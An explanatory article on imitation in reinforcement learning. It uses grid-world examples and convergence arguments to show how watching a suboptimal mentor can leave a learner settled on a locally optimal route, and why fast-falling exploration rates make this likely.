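# How a suboptimal or adversarial demonstrator can lead a reinforcement learner to a locally optimal policy

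## What does it mean for a reinforcement learner to learn from a mentor?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting and receiving numerical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) contrasts it with the more common supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer. After each action, a reinforcement learner observes the reward and the situation that follows, but isn't told which action would have been best in the long run. It has to find that out by trying different actions.

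Learning by trial and error is slow, and a learner can save much of the effort by watching another agent that can already do the task. Bob Price and Craig Boutilier proposed a formal model of this, first in *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (1999) and at greater length in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2003). They call the learner the observer and the watched agent the mentor (other researchers say "demonstrator"). A mentor need not intend to teach, and it may not know it is being watched or may object to it.

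A mentor can also limit what an observer learns, because the observer tends to explore where its mentor went. If the mentor's way of doing the task works but is worse than another, the observer may adopt it and never find the better one.

### A floor with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot works on an office floor of ten open squares around a solid block of wall. It starts in the bottom left square and has to reach a dock in the bottom right. It can go north and follow the corridor around to the dock in eight moves, or go east through an unmarked door and cross a small room to the dock in two.

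```
 6.56     7.29     8.10
 5.90     wall     9.00
 5.31     wall    10.00
 4.78     room     dock
(start)
```

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains the standard vocabulary on grids much like this one. A *state* is everything the agent needs to know to decide what to do, which here is just the square it stands on. An *action* is a choice open to the agent, which here is a move north, east, south or west. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next after an action. On this floor the outcome of an action is certain, but in general an action only fixes the probabilities of the possible next states, written p(s′ | s, a). In Price and Boutilier's basic grid experiment, for instance, the agent ended up somewhere other than intended 10% of the time. Transition probabilities depend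 only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step. Let it be 10 for reaching the dock, which ends the trip, and 0 for every other move. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected *return*, the sum of its rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. With γ = 0.9, a dock n moves away is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, so the route through the door is worth 9.0 and the route through the corridor is worth 4.78. With γ = 1, both routes would be worth 10 and the robot would have no reason to prefer either.

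A *policy* assigns an action to every state (or, more generally, a probability to each action in every state). The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows that policy. The numbers in the diagram are the values under the policy "take the corridor". An *action value* is the expected return from taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards. The corridor policy must also assign an action in the room, so suppose that action is to turn back. Then going east from the start has an action value of only 3.87, because the robot enters the room, comes out again and walks the whole corridor, ten moves in all. Under a policy that continues through the room, going east from the start has an action value of 9.0, because the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards.

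Some policy always does at least as well as every other from every state, and such a policy is the *global optimum*. An agent that knows all the transition probabilities and rewards can compute it. It gives each state the value of its best action, using its present figures for the neighbouring states, and repeats this until the figures stop changing:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

Each such update is called a *backup* because it carries value back from a state to the states that lead to it. A reinforcement learner starts without knowing the transition probabilities, and often without knowing the rewards, so it has to work from estimates.

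### Exploration at a falling rate

An agent must choose between exploiting its estimates, by taking the action it currently rates highest, and exploring, by trying another action to learn more. An agent that always exploits is called greedy. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, compares the greedy agent to a person who always takes the same route to the supermarket. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore explain that a few unlucky early trials can make the best action look worse than a mediocre one. The greedy agent then picks the mediocre one every time, so the best action is "starved of data" and the agent never discovers that it is better.

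The simplest remedy is for the agent to take a random action with probability ε, the *exploration rate*, and otherwise take the action it rates highest. Designers usually start with a high rate and lower it as learning goes on, because random actions reduce reward and an agent with good estimates has less to gain from them. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a thesis, states that this leads to the global optimum if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and its behaviour becomes greedy in the limit, meaning that it always takes the action it rates highest. Small problems can meet both conditions, but in large or continuous ones the agent cannot keep returning to every state, so the guarantee no longer holds.

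When the exploration rate falls to zero, whether the robot ever opens the door can depend on how quickly the rate falls. Suppose the robot currently rates the corridor highest and explores at a rate of 0.1. A random action is east one time in four, so the chance that it opens the door on its next choice at the start is 2.5%. If the designer halves the rate after every such choice, the chances are 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.6% and so on, which add up to 5%. The robot then has about a 95% chance of never opening the door. If the rate instead falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chances have no finite sum, and the robot will eventually open the door.

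Random exploration is also undirected. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out that an agent exploring this way is no more likely to try a promising alternative than a hopeless one. A mentor can provide some direction.

### Three uses of a mentor

The most direct way to learn from a mentor is to copy its actions. In *behavioural cloning*, the designer records which action the mentor took in each state and uses supervised learning to train a policy to choose the same actions. This requires a record of the actions themselves, and Price and Boutilier note that it also assumes the mentor has the same abilities and reward as the learner. The trained policy can fail if it reaches states the mentor never visited, because it has no examples to follow there and each mistake can take it further from the states in the record.

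The second use is to clone the mentor's policy and then use trial and error to improve it based on reward. In the third, which Price and Boutilier call *implicit imitation*, the observer acts and earns its own reward while it watches the mentor move from state to state. It never sees the mentor's actions. If a mentor on a slippery floor tries to go north and slides east, the observer sees only the move east. Price and Boutilier assume that the observer can do whatever the mentor does and that it knows its own reward for each state in advance. They do not assume that the two agents have the same reward function. The observer evaluates the mentor's route by its own reward, and when it updates its estimates, it counts the mentor's move as one more option open to it.

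Only the second and third uses let the learner discover that a different behavior earns more reward than the mentor's. Cloning trains the learner to match the record of what the mentor did, so if the mentor took the corridor, opening the door counts as an error even if it gets the learner to the dock sooner. Price and Boutilier report that successful clones still often outperformed their original mentors, through what the early literature on cloning called the "cleanup effect": the clone picks up the mentor's regular habits and loses its occasional slips. A clone can therefore follow the corridor more steadily than the mentor did, but it has no way to find out that the door is quicker.

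An observer that learns from its own reward has no such limit. If it can do whatever the mentor does, it can follow the mentor's policy, so its best available policy is at least as good as the mentor's. On the office floor, watching a mentor in the corridor shows the robot that it can get 4.78, but not whether it can get more.

A learner that can surpass its mentor may still fail to, and if it starts by copying the mentor, the copy can be the cause. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves that standard cloning sometimes yields a policy that no amount of learning from its own trials can improve. The clone fits the actions in its data so closely that it gives the others zero probability, so it never tries them and cannot learn what reward they bring. The proof concerns actions that the mentor sometimes takes but that are missing from a limited record. The problem is worse for an action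 that the mentor never takes, such as opening the door, because even a larger record would not include it.

*Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026), a paper on scheduling power stations, describes a recurring observation that learning from reward can degrade a good initial policy before the value estimates become reliable. Designers respond by limiting how fast the policy can change, which protects what the learner took from the mentor, including whatever the mentor did badly.

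In implicit imitation, the observer can try any action from the start, but it can still miss the optimal policy if its exploration rate drops before it has tried the alternatives that the mentor never showed.

### Two ways of being stuck

A *local optimum*, for an observer, is a suboptimal policy that its current estimates and level of exploration give it no reason to leave. The same policy on the same floor may be a local optimum for one robot and not for another, because the robots may differ in what they know and how much they explore.

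A robot with a complete and correct map would not stay on the corridor policy. Suppose it starts with that policy and checks each square for a better action. In the room, going east pays 10 at once, while turning back is worth 4.30, so the robot changes its action there to going east. On the next round, going east from the start is worth 9.0 instead of 3.87, which is more than the corridor is worth, so the robot leaves the corridor policy. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe this procedure, called policy iteration, which guarantees that the policy is globally optimal once no single change of action improves it. An observer that stays with the corridor therefore does so because it lacks some information.

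"Local optimum" can also mean a *local maximum* in the parameters of a neural network, the many adjustable numbers that determine its policy. Training changes these numbers in small steps, each in a direction that raises the expected return. At a local maximum, no small change raises the expected return, although a large change might.

Suppose the robot has two adjustable parameters, the probability that it opens the door at the start and the probability that, once in the room, it continues to the dock instead of turning back. If the second probability is 10%, opening the door gives an average return of about 4.39, less than the corridor's 4.78, so training makes the robot open the door less often. Opening the door would give the higher return only if the second probability were above about 18%. When the first probability reaches zero, the robot no longer enters the room, and the second probability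 stops affecting the return. Small changes to either parameter then don't increase the return. The robot is at a local maximum in its parameters and at a local optimum in the observer's sense.

The two traps can also occur separately. An observer that keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state has no network to get stuck in, and one lucky trip through the room can free it. Once the trip reaches the 10, two backups raise the observer's estimate for the door to 9.0. A single lucky trip early in training shifts the robot's two adjustable numbers only slightly, and the average over many trips still favours the corridor. More exploration therefore directly fixes the first kind of trap but may not fix the second.

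### The corridor and the door

Suppose a new robot watches a mentor robot that always takes the corridor. The new robot already has its own reward value for the dock, so after observing a few trips it can calculate that going north from the start is worth 4.78. Neither robot has ever entered the room, so the new robot's estimate for going east is still the initial value its designer chose. Price and Boutilier set that value to zero in their simple examples, where rewards are never negative, so that the squares along the mentor's path would stand out.

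The robot therefore goes north, reaches the dock and collects exactly the reward it expected, which confirms its estimate for the corridor. It takes the same route on the next trip, with a slightly lower exploration rate. It has no evidence against the corridor, so it leaves the door shut, although going through it would have nearly doubled its return. What would have to change in the colleague's route, or in how the robot learns, for it to try the door?

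## How do a mentor's movements change what the observer thinks is worth doing?

Whether the robot tries the door depends on the values it assigns to going north and going east. Price and Boutilier's algorithm specifies how watching a mentor changes those values. The observer starts out knowing its own reward for every state but not where its actions lead. Price and Boutilier justify this assumption by arguing that a designer can often write down what counts as success before learning starts, but may find it harder to describe how the world responds to each action.

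### Counting the mentor's moves

Each time the mentor moves, the observer records the mentor's state before and after the move. From these pairs it estimates pₘ(s′ | s), the probability that a mentor in state s goes next to state s′. If the mentor has left a square 20 times and ended up one square north 18 times, the estimate for north is 90%. Price and Boutilier call this process *model extraction*.

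In the experiments, the observer also has a *prior*, a set of imaginary counts that represent its beliefs before it has any data. It first assumes that any move may end on one of nine squares, the current one and the eight around it. With one imaginary count each, the squares all start with a probability of 1/9. After the 20 observed moves, the estimate for north is 19/29, or 66%, and further observations bring it closer to 90%.

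The observer estimates the effects of its own actions in the same way, but from fewer samples of each action. A mentor with a fixed policy always takes the same action on a given square, so 20 visits provide 20 samples of that action. An observer that tries four actions equally often gets only five samples of each from 20 visits, and it also spends time on squares the mentor never enters.

### One more option in the backup

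The *augmented backup* adds the mentor's move to the options that an ordinary backup compares:

V(s) = R(s) + γ max { maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), Σ pₘ(s′ | s) V(s′) }

R(s) is the observer's own reward for being in state s. The first sum is the expected value of the next state if the observer takes action a, and the inner maximum picks the best such action. The second sum is the expected value of the next state if the observer makes whatever move the mentor makes there. The outer maximum keeps the larger of the two, and γ discounts it by one step. (The reward here belongs to the state the observer is in, whereas the office robot gets its reward on reaching the dock. The difference multiplies the value of every square by 0.9 and changes no comparison, so the figures below keep the earlier convention.)

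If the observer knew exactly where its actions led, the second sum would be redundant, because the mentor's move is one of the observer's own actions. The sum makes a difference only while the observer's estimates of where its actions lead are poor. Price and Boutilier also sketched a version for learners that keep no transition estimates, in which the observer adds a "fictitious" action to its list and updates that action's value from the mentor's moves.

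Both sums use V, the observer's estimate of the best it can do from the next state onwards. The observer can therefore use one step of the mentor's route without following the rest. If it has learned a better option after that step, V(s′) already includes that option's value.

### A guaranteed minimum

Suppose the observer did follow the mentor all the way. Its value would then be

Vₘ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ pₘ(s′ | s) Vₘ(s′)

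The observer combines the mentor's movements with its own reward. A cleaning robot that passes the dock on its rounds gets no reward for docking, but the office robot can still learn from that route how to collect its own reward of 10.

Vₘ can never exceed the optimal value. Suppose the observer starts with Vₘ as its estimate for every state and performs ordinary backups with the true transition probabilities. Each backup takes the value of the observer's best action. One of the available actions reproduces the mentor's move and is worth exactly Vₘ(s) in the first backup, so the result is at least Vₘ(s). Later backups start from estimates at least as high, so they can't bring any value below Vₘ. Repeated backups converge to the optimal value, which must therefore be at least Vₘ everywhere. If the mentor chooses among several actions at random, Vₘ(s) is an average of their values, which can't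 exceed the value of the best one.

The argument requires the observer to have the same abilities as the mentor, so that it can duplicate the mentor's moves, and to have accurate estimates of those moves. The mentor doesn't have to be good, because even an aimless mentor provides a valid lower bound, though a low one.

On the office floor, the optimal values are:

```
 6.56     7.29     8.10
 7.29     wall     9.00
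 8.10     wall    10.00
 9.00    10.00     dock
(start)
```

From the top left corner onwards, the corridor is as good as any other route, and the lower bound from the mentor is exact. The bound is too low on the three squares below that corner, and at the start it is 4.78 but the true value is 9.0. There is no bound for the room because the mentor has never been there.

### When the evidence is thin

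The augmented backup can overvalue states the mentor rarely or never visits, because the observer has to estimate the mentor's move there from a few observations or from the prior alone. The backup takes a maximum, so it favors estimates that are too high, and the observer can't send the mentor back to collect more data.

Price and Boutilier therefore add a *confidence test*. For a given action and next state s′, let α be the number of times the action led to s′ and β the number of times it led anywhere else, including the imaginary counts. The estimated probability of reaching s′ is α/(α + β), and the uncertainty in it is the variance of a Beta distribution:

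αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1))

The variance is 0.083 with one count on each side and 0.0025 with 50 on each side. The observer multiplies the variance for each next state by γ²V(s′)² and adds up the results. The square root of that total, σ, measures how uncertain the action's value is. The observer then subtracts cσ from the estimated value to get a lower bound, where the designer chooses c.

The observer calculates a lower bound for its own best action and for the mentor's move. If its own action has the higher bound, it ignores the mentor at that state and performs an ordinary backup. Otherwise it uses the mentor's move. The observer uses the bounds only to choose between the two estimates, and then assigns the state the full estimate, not its lower bound.

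Suppose one neighbouring square is worth 10, the others are worth nothing, and the observer starts with one imaginary count for each of the nine. With γ = 0.9 and c = 5, the value Price and Boutilier used in their own trial of the test, the figures are:

| Source of the estimate | Estimated value | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor, 90 of 100 observed moves reached the square | 7.51 | 5.92 |
| Mentor, never observed here | 1.00 | −3.47 |
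| Observer, no action tried yet | 1.00 | −3.47 |
| Observer, each action tried 30 times without reaching it | 0.23 | −0.89 |

An observer with no experience of its own accepts the value of 7.51 estimated from a well-observed mentor. An observer that has tried every action 30 times rejects the value of 1.00 attributed to a mentor it has never seen in that state, and uses its own estimate of 0.23. Without the test, it would keep the 1.00 for as long as the mentor stayed away from that state. In one of Price and Boutilier's experiments, an observer without the test got stuck beside rewards it could not reach.

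Price and Boutilier, in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions*, call the bounds crude but good enough to suppress the mentor's influence where necessary. Price (2002), in *Accelerating reinforcement learning through imitation*, later derived a fully Bayesian version, which combines the mentor's data with the observer's prior beliefs and also uses them to direct exploration.

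The test catches poor data about the mentor, but it doesn't help with the door. The robot has no data about going east but plenty about the mentor's move at the start, so the mentor's estimate, which is correct for that move, passes the test.

### Updating wherever the mentor goes

A learner with a large map doesn't have time to recompute every value after every move. Price and Boutilier build on prioritized sweeping, a method that Moore and Atkeson published in 1993. When the value of one state changes, the method puts the states that lead to it in a queue, ordered by how much their own values might change. It then performs a fixed number of backups from the top of the queue. Price and Boutilier's observer does this after each of its own moves and each move it sees the mentor make.

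On the office floor, the mentor's first trip ends with a move into the dock. The observer then performs a backup at the square above the dock, which raises that square's value from 0 to 10. If the observer updated only the square the mentor had just left, each trip would carry value back one more square, and the start would reach 4.78 on the eighth trip. With eight backups per observed move, a single trip can be enough, so the observer can have a value for every square of the corridor before it has moved. Price and Boutilier generally set the number of backups to about the length of the shortest path.

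This also concentrates the observer's computation on the mentor's route. Squares the mentor avoids get a backup only if the observer visits them or a change nearby puts them in the queue.

### Finding the matching action

The observer now knows that the mentor's move is worth making, but not which of its own actions produces it. When the mentor's estimate passes the confidence test, the observer's greedy choice becomes the action whose results look most like the mentor's. For each action a it calculates

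−Σ p(s′ | s, a) log pₘ(s′ | s)

and picks the action with the lowest score. Price and Boutilier describe this as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Strictly, the formula is the cross-entropy, which leaves out one term of the divergence. An action scores low if it tends to lead where the mentor often went.

In one example, a mentor goes north 90% of the time and lands on each of the other eight squares equally often. Each of the observer's actions gets a score, and a lower score means a closer match to the mentor. An untried action, which the observer believes could lead to any of the nine squares, scores 3.91. If the observer tries an action once and lands on the northern square, that action's score falls to 3.53. If it lands anywhere else, the score rises to 3.95, and the untried actions become the closest match. The observer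 therefore keeps trying new actions until one takes it north, where the mentor usually goes.

This is a kind of exploration meant to reproduce the mentor's move, but it can turn up something else by accident. A robot that didn't know which of its actions moved it north would have an even chance of going through the door before it found the right action. The office robot already knows how to go north, so it never goes through the door by mistake.

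Price and Boutilier point out that the observer may take the action closest to the mentor's even when it estimates that another action has a higher value. They argue that this often makes sense, because the observer's early estimates of its own actions vary widely while its data on the mentor are much better. They concede that the choice should account for how much data the observer has on the mentor, which their rule does not. The rule changes only the greedy choice, so random exploration continues as before.

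*Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning in Heterogeneous Action Settings*, by Chrysomallis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, describes a method for neural networks, which have no table of counts for matching the mentor's transitions to the observer's actions. The observer starts with a stored set of the mentor's transitions and compares the result of each of its own moves with every transition in the set. If the move resembles one of them more closely than any earlier move did, the observer records its own action as its best guess at what the mentor did there. It can then train on the mentor's transition or on its own, and it uses the one whose estimated value has changed less since the observer last stored it. This rule chooses between the two sources as the original algorithm's confidence test does, but it uses the stability of the estimates instead of counts. The paper reports that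 the observers learned faster and outperformed suboptimal mentors.

### Why the mentor's path stands out

With all starting values set to zero, the office robot has these estimates after watching its mentor:

```
 6.56     7.29     8.10
 5.90     wall     9.00
 5.31     wall    10.00
 4.78     0.00     dock
(start)
```

The robot's value estimates now increase along the corridor towards the dock, while its estimate for the unvisited room stays at zero. If the robot acts greedily, it follows the corridor to the dock.

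The contrast is a little smaller in Price and Boutilier's own grids, because the prior gives an untried action a small chance of reaching each neighbouring square. In a square next to a goal worth 1, an untried action has an estimated value of 0.1 (0.9 × 1/9), counting only the goal. A well-observed mentor's step that reaches the goal 90% of the time has a value of 0.81, so the observer still heads for the mentor's path.

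The robot estimates the corridor's value correctly but underestimates the door's. Price and Boutilier note that augmented backups can make a value too high but not too low. The error comes from the designer's choice of starting value, and watching this mentor does not correct it.

A designer could set the starting values high instead. If every untried action began at 10, the door would look better than the corridor's 4.78, and the robot would open it on its first trip. On a larger map, though, every untried side turning would also look better than the mentor's path, and the observer would have to try each one before it settled on following the mentor. Low starting values avoid this search, but they steer the observer away from better routes as well as dead ends, because it has no data to tell them apart.

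### A maze with many dead ends

Price and Boutilier measured the benefit by comparing each observer with a control agent that used the same learning method without a mentor. The mentors were experts that took a random action about 1% of the time. On an open 10-by-10 grid, the observer learned faster than the control agent, and both ended with the same optimal values. The advantage grew when the grid was 69% larger. It shrank but remained when the share of moves that did not go as intended rose from 10% to 40%.

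The largest gain came in a 25-by-25 maze with 286 obstacles. The route from one corner to the other took 133 steps, and dead ends of up to 22 steps branched off it. Because the discount factor was 0.98, an agent at the start would value the goal at only about 7% of its reward, even if none of its moves went astray. An unaided agent at the start can't tell which moves lead toward the goal until value from the goal has propagated back along the whole route.

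After about 20,000 steps, the observer had learned values that reliably led it to the goal, and it soon reached the goal about six times per 1,000 steps, the best possible rate. The control agent had not reached the goal by then. It needed about 200,000 steps to learn reliable values, and was then reaching the goal only four times per 1,000 steps. In an earlier paper, Price and Boutilier reported that the control agent needed about 150,000 steps, so the observer was roughly seven to ten times as fast.

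Some of the difference in goal rates arose because the observer's exploration rate fell much more quickly, so it took fewer random steps. Price and Boutilier found that the control agent could not use the same schedule, because reducing its exploration sooner made it learn good values more slowly. The observer could safely explore less because its mentor had already found a near-optimal route and the paths the observer ignored were dead ends.

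### A shortcut the observer would have missed

In another experiment, watching a mentor led the observer to give up a poor route. The observer could reach its goal by a long, safe path, which Price and Boutilier call the scenic route, or by a much shorter passage. Squares lining the passage sent the observer back to the start, so an agent moving at random rarely reached the far end. The mentor regularly went through the passage on its way between two other places. It never went to the observer's goal and had a different reward.

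The observer and the control agent both generally found the scenic route first. The control agent took longer than the observer to find it according to the 2003 paper, but about as long on average according to Price and Boutilier's 1999 account. The observer then switched to the shortcut and almost doubled the rate at which it reached the goal.

The observer switched routes because of the augmented backup. At first the mentor's trips through the passage were worth nothing to the observer, because they didn't lead to any reward it had a path to. Once the observer had found the goal by the scenic route, it had values for the squares near the far end of the passage. Backups then carried those values through the passage along the mentor's recorded moves, until the entrance was worth more than the scenic route. Price and Boutilier note that a mentor walking the other way would not have helped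 unless the observer already knew that moves could be reversed.

Before it found the shortcut, this observer, like the office robot, had a workable route and a better one it hadn't managed to use. But its mentor went through the passage, whereas the office robot's mentor never goes through the door. The robot therefore has no recorded moves to carry the value of the dock back through the room, and it will learn what the room is worth only if it goes in.

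## Why can the observer settle for less than the best policy?

In their 1999 paper, Price and Boutilier state that a learner will converge to an optimal policy whether or not it has a mentor. They repeat the claim in their 2003 paper but add a short section on how a mentor can steer the observer towards a suboptimal policy. The two points are compatible because the guarantee assumes that the exploration rate falls slowly, and in practice it usually doesn't.

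The guarantee holds because watching a mentor changes which action the observer rates highest, but not how often it acts at random. If the exploration rate falls slowly enough, the observer keeps trying every action, and its estimates of where each action leads converge to the true probabilities. It can then compare the mentor's action fairly with all its others, so a poor mentor can delay the discovery of the optimal policy but can't prevent it.

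Designers usually lower the exploration rate faster than this, because a mentor is most useful early in learning and an observer that often acts at random makes little use of what it has seen. Price and Boutilier call the usual rates "practical, but theoretically unsound". Early on, the mentor's policy may look better than the alternatives because the observer has no data on them. The mentor's policy may be the best one, but if a policy that neither agent has tried is better, an observer that explores too little may wrongly conclude that the mentor's policy is optimal.

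A learner without a mentor can also settle for a suboptimal policy, but the risk starts earlier with a mentor because the observer already prefers one route before its first move, when an unaided learner would still be choosing at random.

### Where the better route goes unseen

Price and Boutilier divide the states into three regions to analyse when a mentor helps. In the *explored region*, the observer has tried its actions often enough to predict their effects. In the *augmented region*, it lacks that experience, but the mentor's moves have improved its value estimates. In the *blind region*, it has neither enough experience nor help from the mentor, so it must rely on its prior beliefs.

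They also distinguish *relevant* states, which an agent following the optimal policy might visit, from irrelevant ones. They define the other three regions only within the relevant region, but the same labels can describe any square on the office floor:

| Squares | Before the robot's first trip | After many corridor trips | On the best route from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Augmented | Explored | No |
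| Room | Blind | Blind | Yes |

The corridor changes from augmented to explored as the robot uses it. Price and Boutilier describe this as the normal course of learning with a mentor, in which high values in the augmented region lead the observer to the edge of what it has explored, and it extends the explored region from there. Nothing leads it into the blind region, which it can enter only by exploring at random.

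A mentor is expected to help most when the relevant region is small and the mentor stays inside it. The observer then needs to learn only enough about the irrelevant states to avoid them. On the office floor, however, the mentor raises the values of the corridor squares, which are irrelevant, and the robot avoids the room, which is relevant.

Even a small gap in the observer's knowledge can hide a better route. Price and Boutilier explain that a poor estimate for a single action can spoil the observer's predictions about everything beyond it. For the office robot, the single step from the room to the dock is such a gap.

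The observer also doesn't track which states are blind. Price and Boutilier use the regions only in their analysis.

### Two prizes

This example shows how much a mentor can reduce the chance of finding a better route. A learner makes repeated trips from a start square. One action takes it to square R, whose only exit leads to a prize of 1. The mentor takes this route. The other action takes the learner to square B, where it can either collect a prize of 2 or go to R.

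```
start ----> R ----> prize 1
  |         ^
  v         |
  B --------+
  |
  +----> prize 2
```

The learner knows where every move leads except the last step to each prize, and it values an unknown move at zero. After each trip it updates all its values until they stop changing. It picks at random between actions of equal value. At each choice on trip t, it explores by acting at random with probability 1/(t+1), which is 1/2 on the first trip and 1/3 on the second.

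An observer that has watched the mentor knows that R leads to the prize of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, its estimates before the first trip are:

| Choice | Observer's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| From the start to R | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| From the start to B | 0.81 | 1.80 |
| From B to R | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| From B to the larger prize | 0 | 2.00 |

At the start, the observer prefers R. If it goes to B by chance, it still prefers to go on to R. To find the larger prize, it must therefore act at random twice on the same trip and pick the right one of two actions each time. The chance of this on trip t is

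(1/(2(t+1)))² = 1/(4(t+1)²)

which is 1/16 on the first trip, 1/36 on the second and 1/64 on the third. A trip that misses the prize doesn't change the observer's estimates, so the chance that it never finds the prize is the product

(1 − 1/16)(1 − 1/36)(1 − 1/64)…

John Wallis published a formula in 1656 that gives the value of almost the same product:

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/16)(1 − 1/36)(1 − 1/64)… = 2/π

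Dividing both sides by the first factor, 3/4, leaves 8/(3π), or about 0.85. The chance that the observer ever finds the larger prize is therefore 1 − 8/(3π), or about 15%. The chance is already 13% after ten trips, and an unlimited number of further trips adds only about 2 percentage points.

Now suppose the learner has no mentor. On its first trip every estimate is zero, so it chooses at random. It goes to B with probability 1/2 and then tries the step to the larger prize with probability 1/2, which gives it a 1/4 chance of finding that prize at once. Otherwise it ends up at the prize of 1, and from then on it has the same estimates as the observer. The chance that it misses the larger prize on every later trip is the same product without the factor for the first trip:

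(8/(3π)) ÷ (15/16) = 128/(45π) ≈ 0.905

The chance that it never finds the larger prize is 3/4 of this, or about 68%, so it has about a 32% chance of finding the prize.

The whole difference between 15% and 32% comes from the first trip. On that trip, the unaided learner has a 1/4 chance of finding the larger prize because it doesn't yet prefer a route, while the observer has a 1/16 chance because the mentor has already given it a preference. After that, both learners face the same odds, and both usually settle for the prize of 1.

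The result depends on discounting, which makes the detour through B look slightly worse than going straight to R. Without discounting, the observer would rate the two actions at the start equally and go to B about half the time. It would then need only one random action to find the prize, with a chance of 1/(4(t+1)) on trip t. These chances sum to infinity, so the observer would eventually find the prize with probability 1.

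The office robot can face the same problem of needing two random actions on one trip. If its exploration rate falls as slowly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it is certain to open the door eventually. But suppose it knows that going west from the room leads back to the start. In the room, it then values turning back at 4.30 and an untried step east at zero, so it will turn back unless it acts at random again. The chance of two random actions on one trip falls with the square of the exploration rate.

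### Counting visits instead of trips

In the two-prize example, the exploration rate at B falls on every trip, even when the learner doesn't go there. If the learner first reaches B on trip 100, the rate is already down to about 1%.

Suppose instead that the rate of random action depends on how often the learner has visited each square. On its nth visit to a square, it acts at random with probability 1/(n+1). Every trip begins at the start square, so the rate there is the same as before. At B, the rate is 1/2 on the first visit, 1/3 on the second and so on, however many trips the learner makes between those visits.

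Until the observer finds the larger prize, it goes to B on trip t with probability 1/(2(t+1)). These probabilities (1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on) have an infinite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, independent events whose probabilities have an infinite sum happen infinitely often with probability 1, so the observer would keep returning to B until it found the prize.

On its nth visit to B, it tries the step to the larger prize with probability 1/(2(n+1)). The chance that it misses the prize on every visit is

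(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/6)(1 − 1/8)… = 0

because the fractions being subtracted again have an infinite sum. It therefore finds the larger prize with probability 1, although the mentor has given it the same misleading preference as before.

The observer may still take a very long time to find the prize. On average it goes to B about three times in its first 1,000 trips and about seven times in its first million. Its chance of having found the prize is about 43% after 1,000 trips and 58% after a million.

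### What convergence requires

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) give the general condition in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. In Q-learning, a standard method that updates a table of action values, the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. It can even act entirely at random while it learns, because each update uses the value of the best-rated action in the next state, whichever action the learner actually takes there.

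This ensures that the values become correct, but not that the learner acts on them. For its behaviour to become optimal too, its choices must become greedy in the limit. Singh and colleagues call a learner that meets both requirements "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. They show that an exploration rate of c/n on the nth visit to a state meets both for any c between 0 and 1, provided the learner can get from every state to every other. Their proof needs an extended version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, because a random choice on one visit can change the learner's estimates and so affect what it does on the next.

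*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* says that methods such as lowering the exploration rate to zero meet both conditions in small problems. But the two-prize example has only three squares where the learner makes a move, and a rate of 1/(t+1) on trip t doesn't meet both conditions there. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) is more careful. It notes that a learner whose exploration depends only on the trip number may stop exploring some actions if it becomes greedy too quickly.

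Several exploration rates would be slow enough for the two-prize example, but they differ in how many random actions they require. These figures are for an observer that has watched the mentor:

| Exploration rate | Expected random choices at the start in 1,000 trips | Larger prize found within 1,000 trips | Larger prize ever found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t+1) on trip t | 6.5 | 15% | 15% |
| 1/(n+1) on the nth visit to a square | 6.5 | 43% | 100% |
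| 1/√(t+1) on trip t | 61 | 81% | 100% |
| Always 0.1 | 100 | 92% | 100% |

A fixed rate does best over 1,000 trips, but the learner never stops making random choices. With a rate of 0.1, it takes its preferred action 95% of the time at each square, including when a random choice happens to match that action. Even after finding the larger prize, it reaches that prize on only about 90% of its trips. Singh and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff in which the learner can always respond to new information, but its actions never become fully optimal.

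### Why designers explore less

The condition is harder to meet when a better route needs more random actions. In the two-prize example, the observer had to leave the greedy choice twice on one trip. If it had to do so m times in a row, the chance of this happening on a given trip would be proportional to the mth power of the exploration rate. If the rate falls as a power of the trip number t, it can fall no faster than t to the power −1/m and still meet the condition. With m = 10, the rate on trip 1,000 would still have to be about 50%, so the learner would be acting at random about half the time when most designers would expect it to be following a good route.

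One alternative is to start trips in every state, with every possible first action. In the two-prize example, a learner that sometimes started at B with the step to the larger prize would find it immediately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says these "exploring starts" are infeasible in practice, so designers use random exploration instead. But random exploration doesn't meet the condition in large or continuous problems either.

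A mentor gives designers another reason to stop early. In Price and Boutilier's 25-by-25 maze, the observer's learning curve rises rapidly and then plateaus. An observer that had settled on a mediocre route could produce a similar curve with a lower plateau. A designer looking only at the curve would need to know the best possible rate to tell the difference.

Breaking the condition doesn't always lead to a bad policy. Singh and colleagues note that a purely greedy learner would not, in general, converge to the optimum, but they also list impressive systems that used greedy learning, including the best backgammon program in the world at the time and systems for scheduling space shuttle work and controlling lifts. The condition is enough to guarantee success in any problem of the relevant kind, but a particular problem may be much easier.

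### Would an unaided learner have done better?

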